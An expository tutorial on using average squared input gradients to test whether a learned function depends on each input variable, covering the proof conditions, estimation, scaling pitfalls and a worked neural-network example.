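# Using input gradients to decide which variables a learned function depends on, and how this relates to saliency methods

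## What does it mean for a learned function to depend on an input variable?

A learned function is a rule that a computer fits to examples. It takes a list of numbers, the input variables, and returns another number, such as a house price or the risk that a patient will die within five years. Linear regressions and neural networks are both learned functions. People often fit them to every variable they have measured, and the fitted function may ignore some of those variables. In a linear model, the ignored variables are easy to identify because their coefficients are zero. But a neural network spreads the effect of each input over thousands or billions of weights, so you can't tell from any single weight whether the network ignores a variable.

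If a function doesn't depend on an input variable, its slope with respect to that variable is zero everywhere. So one way to check for dependence is to compute the slope at many points, square each value, and average the squares. This gives one number per variable, which researchers in engineering, statistics and machine learning use under different names. We need to define "depends on" before we can say what we can conclude from this number.

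### Used and unused variables

A function f of variables x_1, …, x_d uses x_j on a domain (the set of input points under discussion) if two points in the domain differ only in x_j and give different outputs, however small the difference. If no such pair exists, f does not use x_j on that domain.

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) express the same condition by saying that f does not depend on x_j if some function g of the remaining variables equals f at every point. They also measure the size of the dependence as the largest difference in output between any two inputs that differ only in x_j, which is zero exactly when f does not depend on x_j.

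The definition is all or nothing, so it is a poor guide to importance. For example, f(x1, x2) = x1 + 0.001·x2 depends on both variables. If both range from −1 to 1, moving x1 across its range changes the output by 2, while moving x2 across its range changes it by only 0.002. But if x2 ranges from 0 to 5,000, as it might if it recorded a weight in grams, it can change the output by 5, even though the slope is still 0.001. How much a variable matters depends on its range as well as on how steep the function is.

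### Partial derivatives and the backward pass

*Structured nonlinear variable selection* (Gregorová, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet, 2018) describes this slope, the partial derivative, as the function's rate of change at a point with respect to one input, with the other inputs held fixed. The input gradient is the list of partial derivatives at one input point. For x1 + 0.001·x2, it is (1, 0.001) at every point. For a curved function, it changes from point to point.

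Neural network software computes input gradients with reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which runs the function once, stores the intermediate results, and then works backward from the output, applying the chain rule at each step. A more obvious method is to change each input slightly in turn and rerun the function, but this takes at least one extra run per input. The size of the change is also hard to choose, because the result doesn't accurately measure the slope if the change is too large and is swamped by rounding errors if it is too small.

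*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) works through the function y = ln(x1) + x1·x2 − sin(x2) at the point (2, 5). The forward pass gives 0.693 for ln(x1), 10 for x1·x2 and −0.959 for sin(x2), so y = 11.652.

1. The output changes at rate 1 with respect to itself.
2. The logarithm and the product enter y with a plus sign, so each has rate 1. The sine enters with a minus sign and has rate −1.
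3. The variable x1 feeds the logarithm, whose slope at 2 is 1/2, and the product, whose slope in x1 is 5. Its partial derivative is 0.5 + 5 = 5.5.
4. The variable x2 feeds the product, whose slope in x2 is 2, and the sine, whose slope at 5 is about 0.284. Its partial derivative is 2 − 0.284, or about 1.716.

One pass yields both derivatives, and one would still be enough with a million inputs. For a single output, the whole computation takes less than six times as much work as running the function, and typically two or three times as much. When Baydin and colleagues timed it on a physics formula with 50 variables, the reverse mode took about twice as long as the formula, and nudging the inputs took almost 29 times as long. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a somewhat higher typical figure, four to five times, and notes that the method also needs more memory,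 because the computer has to keep the intermediate results until the backward pass reaches them.

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, is a special case of this procedure. In training, the pass starts from the model's error and computes its slopes with respect to the weights. To study dependence, we start from an output instead and compute its slopes with respect to the inputs. Each pass covers one output at one input point, so a model with ten outputs needs ten passes per example.

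### Why one point is not enough

An input gradient describes a function only near one point. For example, f(x) = x² depends on x but has slope zero at x = 0. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that depends on x1, x3 and x5 when x0 is positive, and on x9, x11 and x13 otherwise. At a point with x0 = 1, the partial derivatives for x9, x11 and x13 are zero, which could wrongly suggest that the function never uses them. If a function ignores a variable everywhere, its partial derivative for that variable is zero at every point, but a zero at one point doesn't show that the function ignores the variable elsewhere.

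*Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014), a survey of methods that engineers use to study simulation models, treats the dependence on a chosen point as a defect of local slopes that averaging over many points overcomes. The plain average of the slope can still be 0 when a function depends on a variable, because positive and negative slopes cancel. For example, the slope of x² is 2x, so if x is spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1, the average slope is 0, the same as for a function that ignores x. Squaring the slope before averaging prevents the cancellation, and the average of the squared slope, 4x², is 4/3.

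This gives the average squared derivative of variable j:

λ_j = E[(∂f/∂x_j)²]

Here ∂f/∂x_j is the partial derivative and E is the average over a chosen distribution of inputs, usually the one that produced the data. Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from canceling, so λ_j is zero only if the slope is zero at almost every point the distribution covers. Whether this proves that the variable is unused depends on how smooth the function is and on the shape of the region where the data lie.

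Averaging the absolute value of the slope would also prevent cancellation (for x² it gives 1), but squaring is convenient because λ_j then equals the squared mean of the slope plus its variance. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) interprets the mean and spread separately. A clearly nonzero mean with almost no spread points to a linear effect, and a large spread points to a nonlinear one. An input has no relationship with the output only if both are close to zero, which is the same as λ_j being close to zero. For x², the mean slope is zero, so the variance accounts for all of the 4/3.

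In a linear model the slope is the coefficient w_j at every point, so the spread is zero and λ_j = w_j². The measure therefore extends to curved functions the statistician's practice of looking for zero coefficients in linear ones. Rosasco, Villa and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Nonparametric Sparsity and Regularization* to select variables without assuming that the function is linear, or even a sum of separate one-variable curves. They took the square root of λ_j as the importance of a variable. *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) defines λ_j for neural networks and approximates it by averaging over the observed data points. In the xRFM system, a predictor for data in tables, the λ_j form the diagonal of a matrix that Beaglehole and colleagues use to find the inputs relevant for prediction.

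λ_j discards the sign of the derivative, so it does not show whether raising x_j raises or lowers the output. It also does not show where the function depends on each variable. In the example with x0, a global average identifies all seven variables but does not show that the function uses three of them in one region and three others in another. λ_j also depends on the chosen distribution as well as the function. For x², λ is 4/3 when x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and 28/3 when x is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2.

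### Three questions that people confuse

"Does this variable matter?" can mean at least three things:

- Does the function use the variable anywhere on its domain?
- Does the function use it on the support of the data, the region of input space where the data distribution puts probability?
- Is it a relevant variable, one on which the true relation in the world depends, whatever the fitted model does?

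A function can depend on a variable only outside the support of the data. Suppose f(x1, x2) = x1 + max(0, x2 − 100), and x2 never exceeds 100 in the data. Then x2 has no effect over the support, and λ_2 is zero. But at x2 = 150, the second term adds 50 to the output. This is harmless if the model is only ever applied to similar data, but it matters to someone who plans to use the model on a new population, where x2 could exceed 100. No average over the old data will reveal this dependence.

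The variables a model uses can differ from the variables that are relevant to the outcome. An ordinary linear regression fitted to noisy data gives practically every column a nonzero coefficient, even a column of random numbers, so models often use irrelevant variables. A model can also ignore a relevant variable when another input carries the same information. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) gives the example of data that record height in both centimetres and inches. A model may learn from only one of the two columns, although both are equally relevant to the outcome.

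In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used health survey data on 25,535 people to fit a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index, then explained the model with two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. The version that breaks the statistical links between inputs correctly gave body mass index no credit, since the model does not use it. The version that respects those links gave it some credit because it correlates with inputs the model does use. That credit reflects a relationship in the data that no derivative of this model could reveal, though it does not prove that body mass index affects mortality.

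Exact copies make all three questions harder. Raskutti and colleagues consider two inputs that are always equal, x1 = x2, and the function f = ½·x1 + ½·x2. On the whole plane, f uses both variables; for example, f(0, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 1. But the data all lie on the line x1 = x2, where no two points differ in only one variable, so by the definition above f uses neither variable on the support. Once x2 is known, x1 also adds no information about the outcome. Yet the average squared derivative with respect to each variable is ¼, because a partial derivative measures the effect of changing one variable alone, which moves the point off the line.

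Raskutti and colleagues distinguish several meanings of relevance, including association with the outcome, information beyond what the other variables provide, and causal effect. If X causes M and M alone causes Y, then changing X changes Y, but a forecaster who already knows M does not need X to predict Y. An input gradient of a fitted model does not directly measure any of these kinds of relevance. It describes the model, and drawing conclusions about the world from it requires further assumptions about the data and about how well the model fits.

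### Who asks, and why

Scientists ask which variables a learned function depends on so that they can choose variables to study. A biologist with measurements of a thousand genes wants a short list of relevant genes for the next experiment, and the model is only a means of finding them. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response determined by 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by Shapley values that account for correlations recovered more of the true 40 than ranking them by Shapley values that credit only the genes the model uses. Input gradients can still help find relevant variables under some assumptions. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (2025) proves that, under explicit conditions on the data and the network's starting weights, selecting variables by their averaged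 input gradients can asymptotically control the expected share of false selections.

Auditors and engineers want to know about the model itself. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) describes an engineer who checks whether a model works as intended and cares only about the variables it uses. A lender may have to show that its model ignores a protected attribute such as sex. Under one interpretation of fairness that Raskutti and colleagues discuss, the model's partial derivative with respect to that attribute must be zero. If the attribute is coded 0 or 1, it is simpler to flip the code and compare the outputs. Under another interpretation, the predictions must be statistically independent of the attribute. A model can fail that test even if the attribute is not an input, if other inputs correlate with it.

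An applicant whom a bank has turned down wants to know what to change, and only changes to variables that the bank's model uses can help. Chen and colleagues tested this on records from a lending site. They ranked each applicant's features, set up to ten of them to their average values one after another, and watched the predicted odds of default. The odds fell far more when they gave credit only to variables in the model than when they also gave credit to correlated variables. The gradient at the applicant's own data point is a natural place to start looking for these variables, and saliency maps, which score each input of one example, begin from that idea.

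## When does a zero average squared derivative prove that a variable is unused?

If a function does not depend on x_j, its average squared derivative λ_j is zero. But some functions depend strongly on x_j and still have λ_j = 0. They may change with x_j only where there are no data, or they may change in jumps, with a slope of zero on either side of each jump. So λ_j = 0 proves that x_j is unused only if the function, the domain and the distribution meet certain conditions.

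### From unused to zero

If f does not use x_j on a domain, then moving a point of the domain a small distance h along the x_j axis does not change the output, so the change in output divided by h is 0. The partial derivative is the limit of this ratio as h shrinks to 0, so it is also 0. This is true at every point, so λ_j = 0 for any distribution on the domain.

The argument assumes that the point can move a little along the x_j axis without leaving the domain. It can't on the line x1 = x2, which is why ½·x1 + ½·x2 had nonzero derivatives there even though neither variable counted as used. It always can on a box or any other open region, so the argument also works in reverse there, and the function uses x_j if λ_j is above zero. A single point with a nonzero partial derivative is enough, because some nearby point that differs only in x_j must give a different output.

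### From zero to unused

The converse relies on the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrating a function's slope from one point to another gives the change in the function between them. For f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2², moving x2 from 0 to 1 changes the output by ∫₀¹ 2t dt = 1, whatever x1 is. If the slope were zero at every point along the way, the output would not change.

Suppose that f is continuous on an open domain and that λ_j = 0. Then f does not use x_j on the domain if three conditions hold:

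- Integrating ∂f/∂x_j along any line parallel to the x_j axis recovers the changes in f along that line.
- Every line parallel to the x_j axis that meets the domain meets it in one unbroken interval.
- The averaging distribution covers the domain, so that every part of the domain with positive volume has positive probability.

The proof takes four steps.

1. Since λ_j = 0, ∂f/∂x_j is zero except on a set of points with zero probability.
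2. Since the distribution covers the domain, this exceptional set has zero volume. If the derivative is continuous, the set is empty, because a nonzero derivative at one point would stay nonzero throughout a small ball around it, and the ball has positive volume.
3. Take two points a and b in the domain that differ only in x_j. They lie on a line parallel to the x_j axis, and the line meets the domain in one interval, so the whole segment between a and b is in the domain.
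4. The change f(b) − f(a) is the integral of ∂f/∂x_j along this segment. The derivative is zero there, so f(a) = f(b).

No two points that differ only in x_j give different outputs, and that is the definition of an unused variable.

Step 4 needs more care if the derivative jumps, as it does in many neural networks, because the segment from a to b might lie inside the exceptional set. But that set has zero volume, so it covers zero length on almost every nearby parallel segment. The two ends of each such segment therefore have equal outputs, and since f is continuous, so do a and b.

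Boxes, balls and other convex domains satisfy the condition on lines for every variable. A uniform distribution covers a box, and a normal distribution with independent components covers the whole space.

### Gaps in the data

Rosasco and colleagues give an example in which the data are spread evenly over two separate intervals, from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. The output is −1 on the left interval and 1 on the right. The function is constant on each interval, so its derivative is zero everywhere on the support and λ is zero, even though x alone determines the output. The integral in step 4 can't cross the gap between the intervals. If the domain is the whole interval from −2 to 2, it has no gap, but the distribution doesn't cover it because there is no probability between −1 and 1.

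A very small neural network can learn this function exactly. The formula max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1) − 1 equals −1 up to x = −1, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and equals 1 from there on. Its slope is nonzero only between −1 and 1, where there are no data. The earlier example x1 + max(0, x2 − 100) fails for the same reason, because it varies with x2 only above x2 = 100, where there are also no data.

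An input coded 0 or 1 is an extreme case of a gap in the data, because no values fall between the two. The function 3x² − 2x³ is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and its slope, 6x − 6x², is zero at both. The average squared derivative over the data is therefore λ = 0, even though the variable completely determines the output.

In the two-interval example, Rosasco and colleagues present x as a relevant variable with a zero derivative. This also conflicts with the formal definition they adopt later, by which a variable is irrelevant if its derivative is zero almost everywhere under the data distribution. Their theorem that the method keeps every relevant variable, given enough data, relies on the formal definition, so it doesn't guarantee that the method keeps a variable like x.

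### Why a connected domain is not enough

Rosasco and colleagues state that a zero average implies that f is constant in the variable if f is continuously differentiable and the support is connected, meaning all in one piece. This is correct with a single input, because a connected part of a line is an interval, but false with two or more inputs.

Suppose the domain is shaped like a thick U. Its base runs from x1 = 0 to 3 and from x2 = −1 to 0. A left arm, with x1 between 0 and 1, and a right arm, with x1 between 2 and 3, extend from the base up to x2 = 1. Let f be 0 in the base and the left arm, and x2² in the right arm. Both x2² and its slope 2·x2 are 0 where the right arm joins the base, so f is continuously differentiable.

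Neither formula contains x1, so ∂f/∂x1 is zero throughout the U and λ_1 = 0. But f(0.5, 1) = 0 and f(2.5, 1) = 1, and these two points differ only in x1. Predicting f near the top of the U therefore requires knowing x1 to tell which arm the point is in.

A connected domain guarantees a path between the two points, but the proof needs a straight path parallel to the x1 axis. Here the path has to go down the left arm, across the base and up the right arm. The output changes with x2 on the way up, so the change contributes to λ_2 instead of λ_1. If the data are spread evenly over the U, λ_2 is 4/15. A connected domain would be enough if every partial derivative were zero, since the output would stay the same along any path.

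The condition on lines can hold for one variable and fail for another. Every vertical line through the U meets it in a single interval, so on this domain a zero λ_2 would prove that x2 is unused. Real data can have a similar shape when some combinations of values never occur.

### Functions that change without a slope

A step function that equals 0 for x < 0 and 1 for x ≥ 0 has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the jump, where the derivative is undefined. A single point doesn't affect an average over a continuous distribution, so λ = 0 even though the function depends on x. This is true even if the data cover the whole domain.

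Decision trees are step functions in many variables. A tree sorts inputs into groups using thresholds, such as age above or below 60, and returns one fixed number for each group. Random forests and boosted trees combine the outputs of many such trees, so they are also flat between thresholds. For all of these models, λ_j is zero for every variable, including those that matter most. Inspecting the thresholds is better, because a variable that appears in none of them is unused. A classifier's final label also changes in jumps, so people usually differentiate the logit (the classifier's raw score for a class) or the predicted probability.

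Requiring f to be continuous rules out jumps, but it doesn't ensure that integrating the slope recovers the function. The standard counterexample is the Cantor function, which rises continuously from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. It equals ½ on the middle third of the interval, ¼ and ¾ on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on without end. The flat stretches have a total length of 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + … = 1, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and λ = 0 for a uniform distribution. After ten rounds, the entire rise takes place within 1,024 intervals whose combined length is only about 0.017. In the limit, it takes place on a set of points whose total length is zero.

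The Cantor function is not absolutely continuous. A function is absolutely continuous if its total change over a collection of intervals must become small whenever their total length does, and this is exactly the property that lets us recover the function by integrating its slope. Any function with a limit on its steepness is absolutely continuous along every line. That includes neural networks with the usual activation functions, so in practice this condition matters for trees and other models with jumps.

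### Analytic functions

Rosasco and colleagues deal with gaps in the support by considering only functions that, essentially, must be constant everywhere if they are constant on an open interval. Real analytic functions have this property. A function is real analytic if, near each point, it equals its Taylor series, the infinite polynomial built from its derivatives at that point. Polynomials, exponentials, the sigmoid and tanh are all real analytic. Sums, products and compositions of such functions are too, so a network with sigmoid or tanh units is analytic on the whole space.

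*The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) uses elementary calculus to prove that a real analytic function on a connected open domain is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. If f is analytic, so is its derivative ∂f/∂x_j. Suppose λ_j = 0 and the distribution has a density, so that sets of zero volume have zero probability. Then the derivative is zero on a set of positive volume, and therefore on the whole space. The whole space contains every line in full, so step 4 applies along each line, and f does not depend on x_j anywhere.

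For these functions, the shape of the support no longer matters, and the conclusion also holds outside the data. A tanh network with λ exactly zero on the two intervals can't return −1 on one and 1 on the other. The distribution must still have a density. The polynomial 3x² − 2x³ is analytic, but it had λ = 0 when all the data were at 0 and 1. For the same reason, a derivative of zero at a finite set of sampled points doesn't by itself prove that the variable is unused.

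The function also has to be analytic on the whole space, not just on the domain. Suppose the domain is the air just above a spiral ramp in a car park, and f is the total angle a driver has turned through since the entrance. Moving straight up a few centimetres doesn't change the angle, so the derivative with respect to height is zero, and f is analytic on this domain. But f is 2π larger at the point directly overhead on the next turn of the ramp, so it does depend on height.

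ReLU networks, whose units compute max(0, z), are not analytic. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) describes them as continuous functions that divide the space into finitely many flat-sided regions, with one linear formula plus a constant on each. Such a network can be flat in x_j in one region and steep in the next, like the two-interval example. If the data cover a box, a zero average still proves that the variable is unused inside that box, but not outside it.

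Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is real analytic in its weights and its input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. Their proof requires an analytic activation function, such as tanh or GELU, and a small positive constant in the normalization layers. But a vocabulary is finite, so the embeddings that occur in practice are isolated points. Their distribution has no density, so an average squared derivative of zero would not prove that the model ignores a coordinate.

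Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, use analyticity to extend a reference predictor to instructions that never appeared with a given task in pretraining. They point out that the pretraining distribution alone does not determine the values for those combinations. Likewise, an analytic model that does not depend on x_j on its data does not depend on it anywhere, but the true relation may still depend on x_j outside the data.

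The guarantee also requires λ to be exactly zero. The function tanh(5x) comes within 0.0001 of the required outputs on the two intervals, and its λ there is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Rounding can also turn a positive λ into a computed zero. The function tanh(20x) is analytic and has a positive λ, but in standard double precision its output on the data rounds to exactly 1 or −1. Software usually computes the slope as 20·(1 − tanh²(20x)), so the computed slope and λ are both exactly 0.

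### The price of assuming analyticity

In kernel methods, whether f is guaranteed to be real analytic depends on the kernel. These methods build a function by adding weighted copies of a kernel centred on the data points. The most popular choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ sets the width. Karvonen (2021), in *Bumps and polynomials in RKHSs of translation-invariant kernels*, shows that every function in the space generated by this kernel is real analytic. The Matérn kernels, which are less smooth, generate spaces that contain bump functions, which are nonzero inside a small ball and zero outside it. Adding a bump in a region without data can make f depend on x_j there without changing λ_j.

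An infinitely differentiable function can still be flat in one region and vary in another. One example is the function that equals exp(−1/(1 − x²)) between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. In Karvonen's results, whether a kernel's space contains such functions depends on how quickly the kernel's high-frequency components shrink. If they shrink exponentially or faster, every function in the space is analytic, so the space contains none of them.

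Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, recommend a low-order Matérn kernel as a reasonable default instead of an analytic one. Using an analytic kernel means assuming that a function's values near any one point determine it everywhere, which they call "rarely, if ever, true". In their example, all the data lie in the square where both inputs are between 1 and 2. In the neighbouring square between 0 and 1, the Gaussian model has almost no uncertainty, while the uncertainty of the Matérn models grows quickly. An analyst who switches to a Matérn kernel gets more realistic uncertainty but can no longer infer from a zero derivative on the data that the derivative is zero elsewhere.

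### Functions on the whole of R^d

In *Learning Sparse Nonparametric DAGs*, Zheng and colleagues (2020) use squared derivatives to learn causal graphs, which are diagrams of which variables drive which others. They state that a function f is independent of x_k if and only if the integral of (∂f/∂x_k)² over R^d, the space of all lists of d real numbers, is zero. They assume that f and its derivatives are square-integrable, meaning that their squares have finite integrals over R^d. The integral isn't weighted by probability, so all points count equally.

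Under these assumptions, the equivalence is true but almost trivial, because the zero function is the only square-integrable function that ignores a variable. For example, the function exp(−x1²) on the plane ignores x2. The integral of its square over the strip with x2 between −L and L is about 2.5·L, which grows without limit as L increases, so the function is not square-integrable. The same is true of any other nonzero function that ignores a variable.

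Zheng and colleagues also treat linear functions as a special case, but a nonzero linear function is not square-integrable on R^d, and the integral of its squared slope w_k² is infinite unless w_k = 0. Using a bounded domain or a probability distribution fixes this. Under a standard normal distribution, for example, x1² has λ_1 = 4 and λ_2 = 0, and the proof above applies because the distribution has positive density everywhere. For a linear function under the same distribution, √λ_k = |w_k|. This loses the sign of w_k, but their method squares the weights anyway when it checks a graph for cycles.

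The Gaussian kernel has the same problem. Karvonen shows that functions in its space on R^d tend to zero far from the origin, whereas a function that ignores x_j keeps its value however far x_j moves. So the only function in the space that ignores a variable is zero. This is also true on a bounded domain, because the functions are analytic, and one that ignored x_j on an open patch would ignore it everywhere. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021) extends a related result, that the Gaussian space contains no nonzero constants, to a much larger class of kernels. The Gaussian kernel therefore satisfies the requirement of Rosasco and colleagues only because every nonzero function in its space uses every variable. Polynomial kernels, their other suggestion, do not have this problem, since a polynomial such as x1² can ignore x2.

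A neural network's output may also not depend on a variable at all, and you can sometimes tell this from the weights alone. If every first-layer weight attached to x_k is zero, x_k can't affect the output for any data. Zheng and colleagues prove that if a network can represent a function that doesn't depend on x_k, it can also represent that function with these weights at zero. This is because the function's output stays the same when x_k is set to 0, which has the same effect as setting the weights on x_k to 0. But nonzero weights don't prove that the output depends on the variable. A network that computes tanh(x1) in two hidden units and subtracts one from the other has nonzero weights on x1, but its output is always 0.

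## How is the measure estimated, and how small must it be to count as zero?

λ_j is an average over a whole distribution of inputs, but in practice we only have a finite set of data points. The data-point estimate averages over n of them instead:

λ̂_j = (1/n) · Σ_i (∂f/∂x_j at point i)²

For a network trained in the ordinary way, λ̂_j is almost never exactly zero, even if x_j is a column of random numbers. How small it must be to count as zero depends on what we want to know. Any slope larger than rounding error shows that the fitted function uses x_j. To decide whether x_j is relevant to the outcome, we also need to know how large λ̂_j tends to be for irrelevant variables. Most of the statistical work on this measure concerns relevance.

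### Computing the estimate

1. Put the inputs on a common scale, usually by subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Choose one output to differentiate. For a classifier, this means choosing a class, and either its logit or its probability.
3. Choose the points, preferably ones that played no part in training.
4. Run one backward pass per point to get the input gradient there.
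5. Square each partial derivative and then average over the points.
6. Divide the standard deviation of the squared derivatives by √n to get a standard error.

Software can compute gradients at many points at once by adding up the outputs and running a single backward pass on the sum. Each output depends only on its own inputs, so the pass returns a separate gradient for every point. This doesn't work if the network mixes examples, as batch normalization does in training mode.

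For f(x) = x² with x uniform between −1 and 1, the squared slope has a mean of 4/3 and a standard deviation of about 1.19. The standard error of the estimated mean is therefore 0.12 with 100 points and 0.004 with 100,000. This standard error covers only the variation from the choice of points, with the network held fixed. It doesn't include any change in λ̂_j from retraining the network on new data or from different starting weights.

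### Units and scaling

Suppose a model's predicted house price falls by 5 dollars for every metre between the house and the nearest station. The slope is −5, so λ = 25. If we measure the distance in kilometres, the slope is −5,000 and λ is 25 million. The predictions are the same, but λ is a million times as large. In general, dividing a variable by c multiplies its λ by c².

*NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) presents a software package that computes these derivatives for neural networks, and warns that the results can be misleading unless the user normalizes the inputs first. Users normally divide each input by its standard deviation, which multiplies the original λ_j by the variance of x_j. This makes λ_j sensitive to outliers. For example, a few very large incomes raise the standard deviation of income, and with it the λ for income, even if the model treats everyone else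 exactly as before. Dividing by the interquartile range could produce a different ranking.

The units of the output also matter, since predicting in thousands of dollars instead of dollars divides every λ by a million. An exact zero stays zero whatever the units, but a cutoff such as 0.001 can't be interpreted without knowing how the analyst scaled the inputs and the output.

### Binary and categorical inputs

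The derivative can completely miss the effect of a variable coded 0 or 1, as in the earlier example 3x² − 2x³. The remedy is to replace the derivative with the difference between the outputs at x_j = 1 and x_j = 0, then square it and average over the data points. This takes two forward passes per point and no backward pass.

Multiplying the result by p(1 − p), where p is the share of ones in the data, makes it comparable with the λ of standardized continuous variables. This factor is the variance of the binary variable, so in a linear model the scaled result and λ both equal the squared coefficient times the variance.

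Categorical variables need more care because software usually turns each one into several columns. Suppose a variable has three categories, A, B and C, each with a column that is 1 if the example belongs to that category and 0 otherwise. The function 10·A + 10·B + 10·C always returns 10, because exactly one column is 1, so it does not depend on the category. Yet its partial derivative with respect to each column is 10, so each λ is 100. Switching an example to another category changes two columns together and correctly gives a difference of zero. For a count, such as the number of bedrooms, the natural comparison is between neighbouring values.

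Computing a difference can also require inputs that never occur. If we change a pregnant patient's recorded sex to male, the difference in output mostly reflects how the model happens to extrapolate.

### What a finite set of points can miss

The function cos(2πNx) equals 1 and has slope zero at every multiple of 1/N. With N = 10 and data at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, the data-point estimate and its standard error are both exactly 0. But the function falls to −1 halfway between neighbouring points, and its true λ over [0, 1] is 2π²N², or about 1,974.

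This example depends on the grid happening to line up with the function, and a single random point would almost certainly reveal the nonzero slope. But random points can still miss a small region where the slope is nonzero. If that region has a probability of 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 independent points all miss it 37% of the time. When none of n independent points has a nonzero slope, we can be 95% confident that the region's probability is below about 3/n. This bound is useful for ReLU networks, which can be flat in x_j over large regions. It requires points that weren't used in training, because training shapes the network around the points it uses.

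Smoothness also helps by limiting the slope between sample points. If the slope can't change by more than M per unit of distance, and it is zero at points spaced h apart, it can't exceed M·h/2 anywhere between them. For cos(2πNx), M is 4π²N², which is too large for this limit to be useful. In many dimensions, h is large even with many points. For example, 100,000 points in eight dimensions are only about as dense as a grid with four points along each axis.

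### A good fit can have bad slopes

Suppose the true relation is f(x) = 0, so x is irrelevant, and the fitted function is sin(nx)/n on the interval from 0 to 2π. The error shrinks to zero as n grows. With n = 1,000 it never exceeds 0.001, which most analysts would accept. But the slope is cos(nx), so λ, the average squared slope, is ½ for every positive whole number n. The function sin(x), whose output varies between −1 and 1, has the same λ.

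*Sparse deep neural networks for nonparametric estimation in high-dimensional sparse regression* (Wu and Li, 2024) gives a more extreme version, sin(nx)/nᵏ with k between 0 and 1. With k = ½ and n = 10,000, the error is at most 0.01, but the slope reaches 100 and λ is 5,000.

These examples contradict a reassurance that Pizarroso and colleagues offer, that the derivatives will be the same whatever the network's structure and training, as long as it predicts accurately enough. That is true only if something also limits how sharply the fitted function can bend. Let e be the difference between the fitted and true functions on an interval. If e is zero at both ends, integration by parts gives

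average of (e′)² = −average of (e · e″)

The right-hand side is at most the root-mean-square size of e times that of its second derivative, e″. For e = sin(nx)/n, these sizes are 1/(n√2) and n/√2. Their product is always ½ because e″ grows at the same rate as e shrinks. If e″ stays bounded while e goes to zero, the slopes do converge.

Wu and Li use a version of this argument for deep networks. They limit the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which bounds the slopes and the curvature, and prove that the slopes then converge to the true ones. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the mean squared error of the fit shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data, while the bound for the slopes shrinks with the fourth root, so halving it takes sixteen times as much. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors may shrink faster.

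The theorem also assumes that the true and fitted functions both have zero slope perpendicular to the domain's boundary at every point on that boundary. On a box, this rules out even a linear function such as 0.1·x, whose slope is 0.1 everywhere, including at the edges.

The choice of activation function matters because some activations have no bounded second derivative. The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1, so Wu and Li consider it unsuitable and use softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth curve of similar shape. They tested both on data with 100 inputs, 5 of them relevant, and 50 to 100 training examples. Prediction and slope errors fell with both activations as the number of examples grew, but the slope errors exceeded the prediction errors by much more with ReLU than with softplus.

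*Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different activation. Its theory requires units that compute max(0, x)ᵖ with p of at least 2, which have continuous slopes.

ReLU networks with accurate average slopes do exist. For example, a ReLU network can exactly represent a function made of 20 straight segments that join points on the curve x² between −1 and 1. The λ of this function is 1.330, against 1.333 for x². But these theories don't guarantee that training will find such a network.

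### A worked example

Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, tried the measure on a function whose derivatives are known:

Y = 8 + X1² + X2·X3 + cos(X4) + exp(X5·X6) + 0.1·X7 + noise

The eight inputs were independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and X8 was irrelevant. The noise was normal with a standard deviation of 0.01. The training set had 100,000 examples, and the network had one hidden layer of 25 sigmoid units. The network's mean squared error on test data was 0.00031, compared with 0.35 for a linear regression.

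The exact λ of each variable follows from the formula:

- For X1, λ_1 = 4/3, as for x² earlier.
- For X2, the slope is X3, and the average of X3² is 1/3, so λ_2 = 1/3. By symmetry, λ_3 is the same.
- For X4, the slope is −sin(X4), and the average of its square is ½ − sin(2)/4, or about 0.273.
- For X5, the slope is X6·exp(X5·X6), and the average of its square is (2·cosh 2 − sinh 2)/8, or about 0.487. By symmetry, λ_6 is the same.
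- For X7, the slope is 0.1 everywhere, so λ_7 = 0.01.

| Variable | Where it appears | Exact λ | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | X1² | 1.333 | 1.31 |
| X2 | X2·X3 | 0.333 | 0.332 |
| X3 | X2·X3 | 0.333 | 0.331 |
| X4 | cos(X4) | 0.273 | 0.267 |
| X5 | exp(X5·X6) | 0.487 | 0.480 |
| X6 | exp(X5·X6) | 0.487 | 0.479 |
| X7 | 0.1·X7 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| X8 | nowhere | 0 | 0.0000042 |

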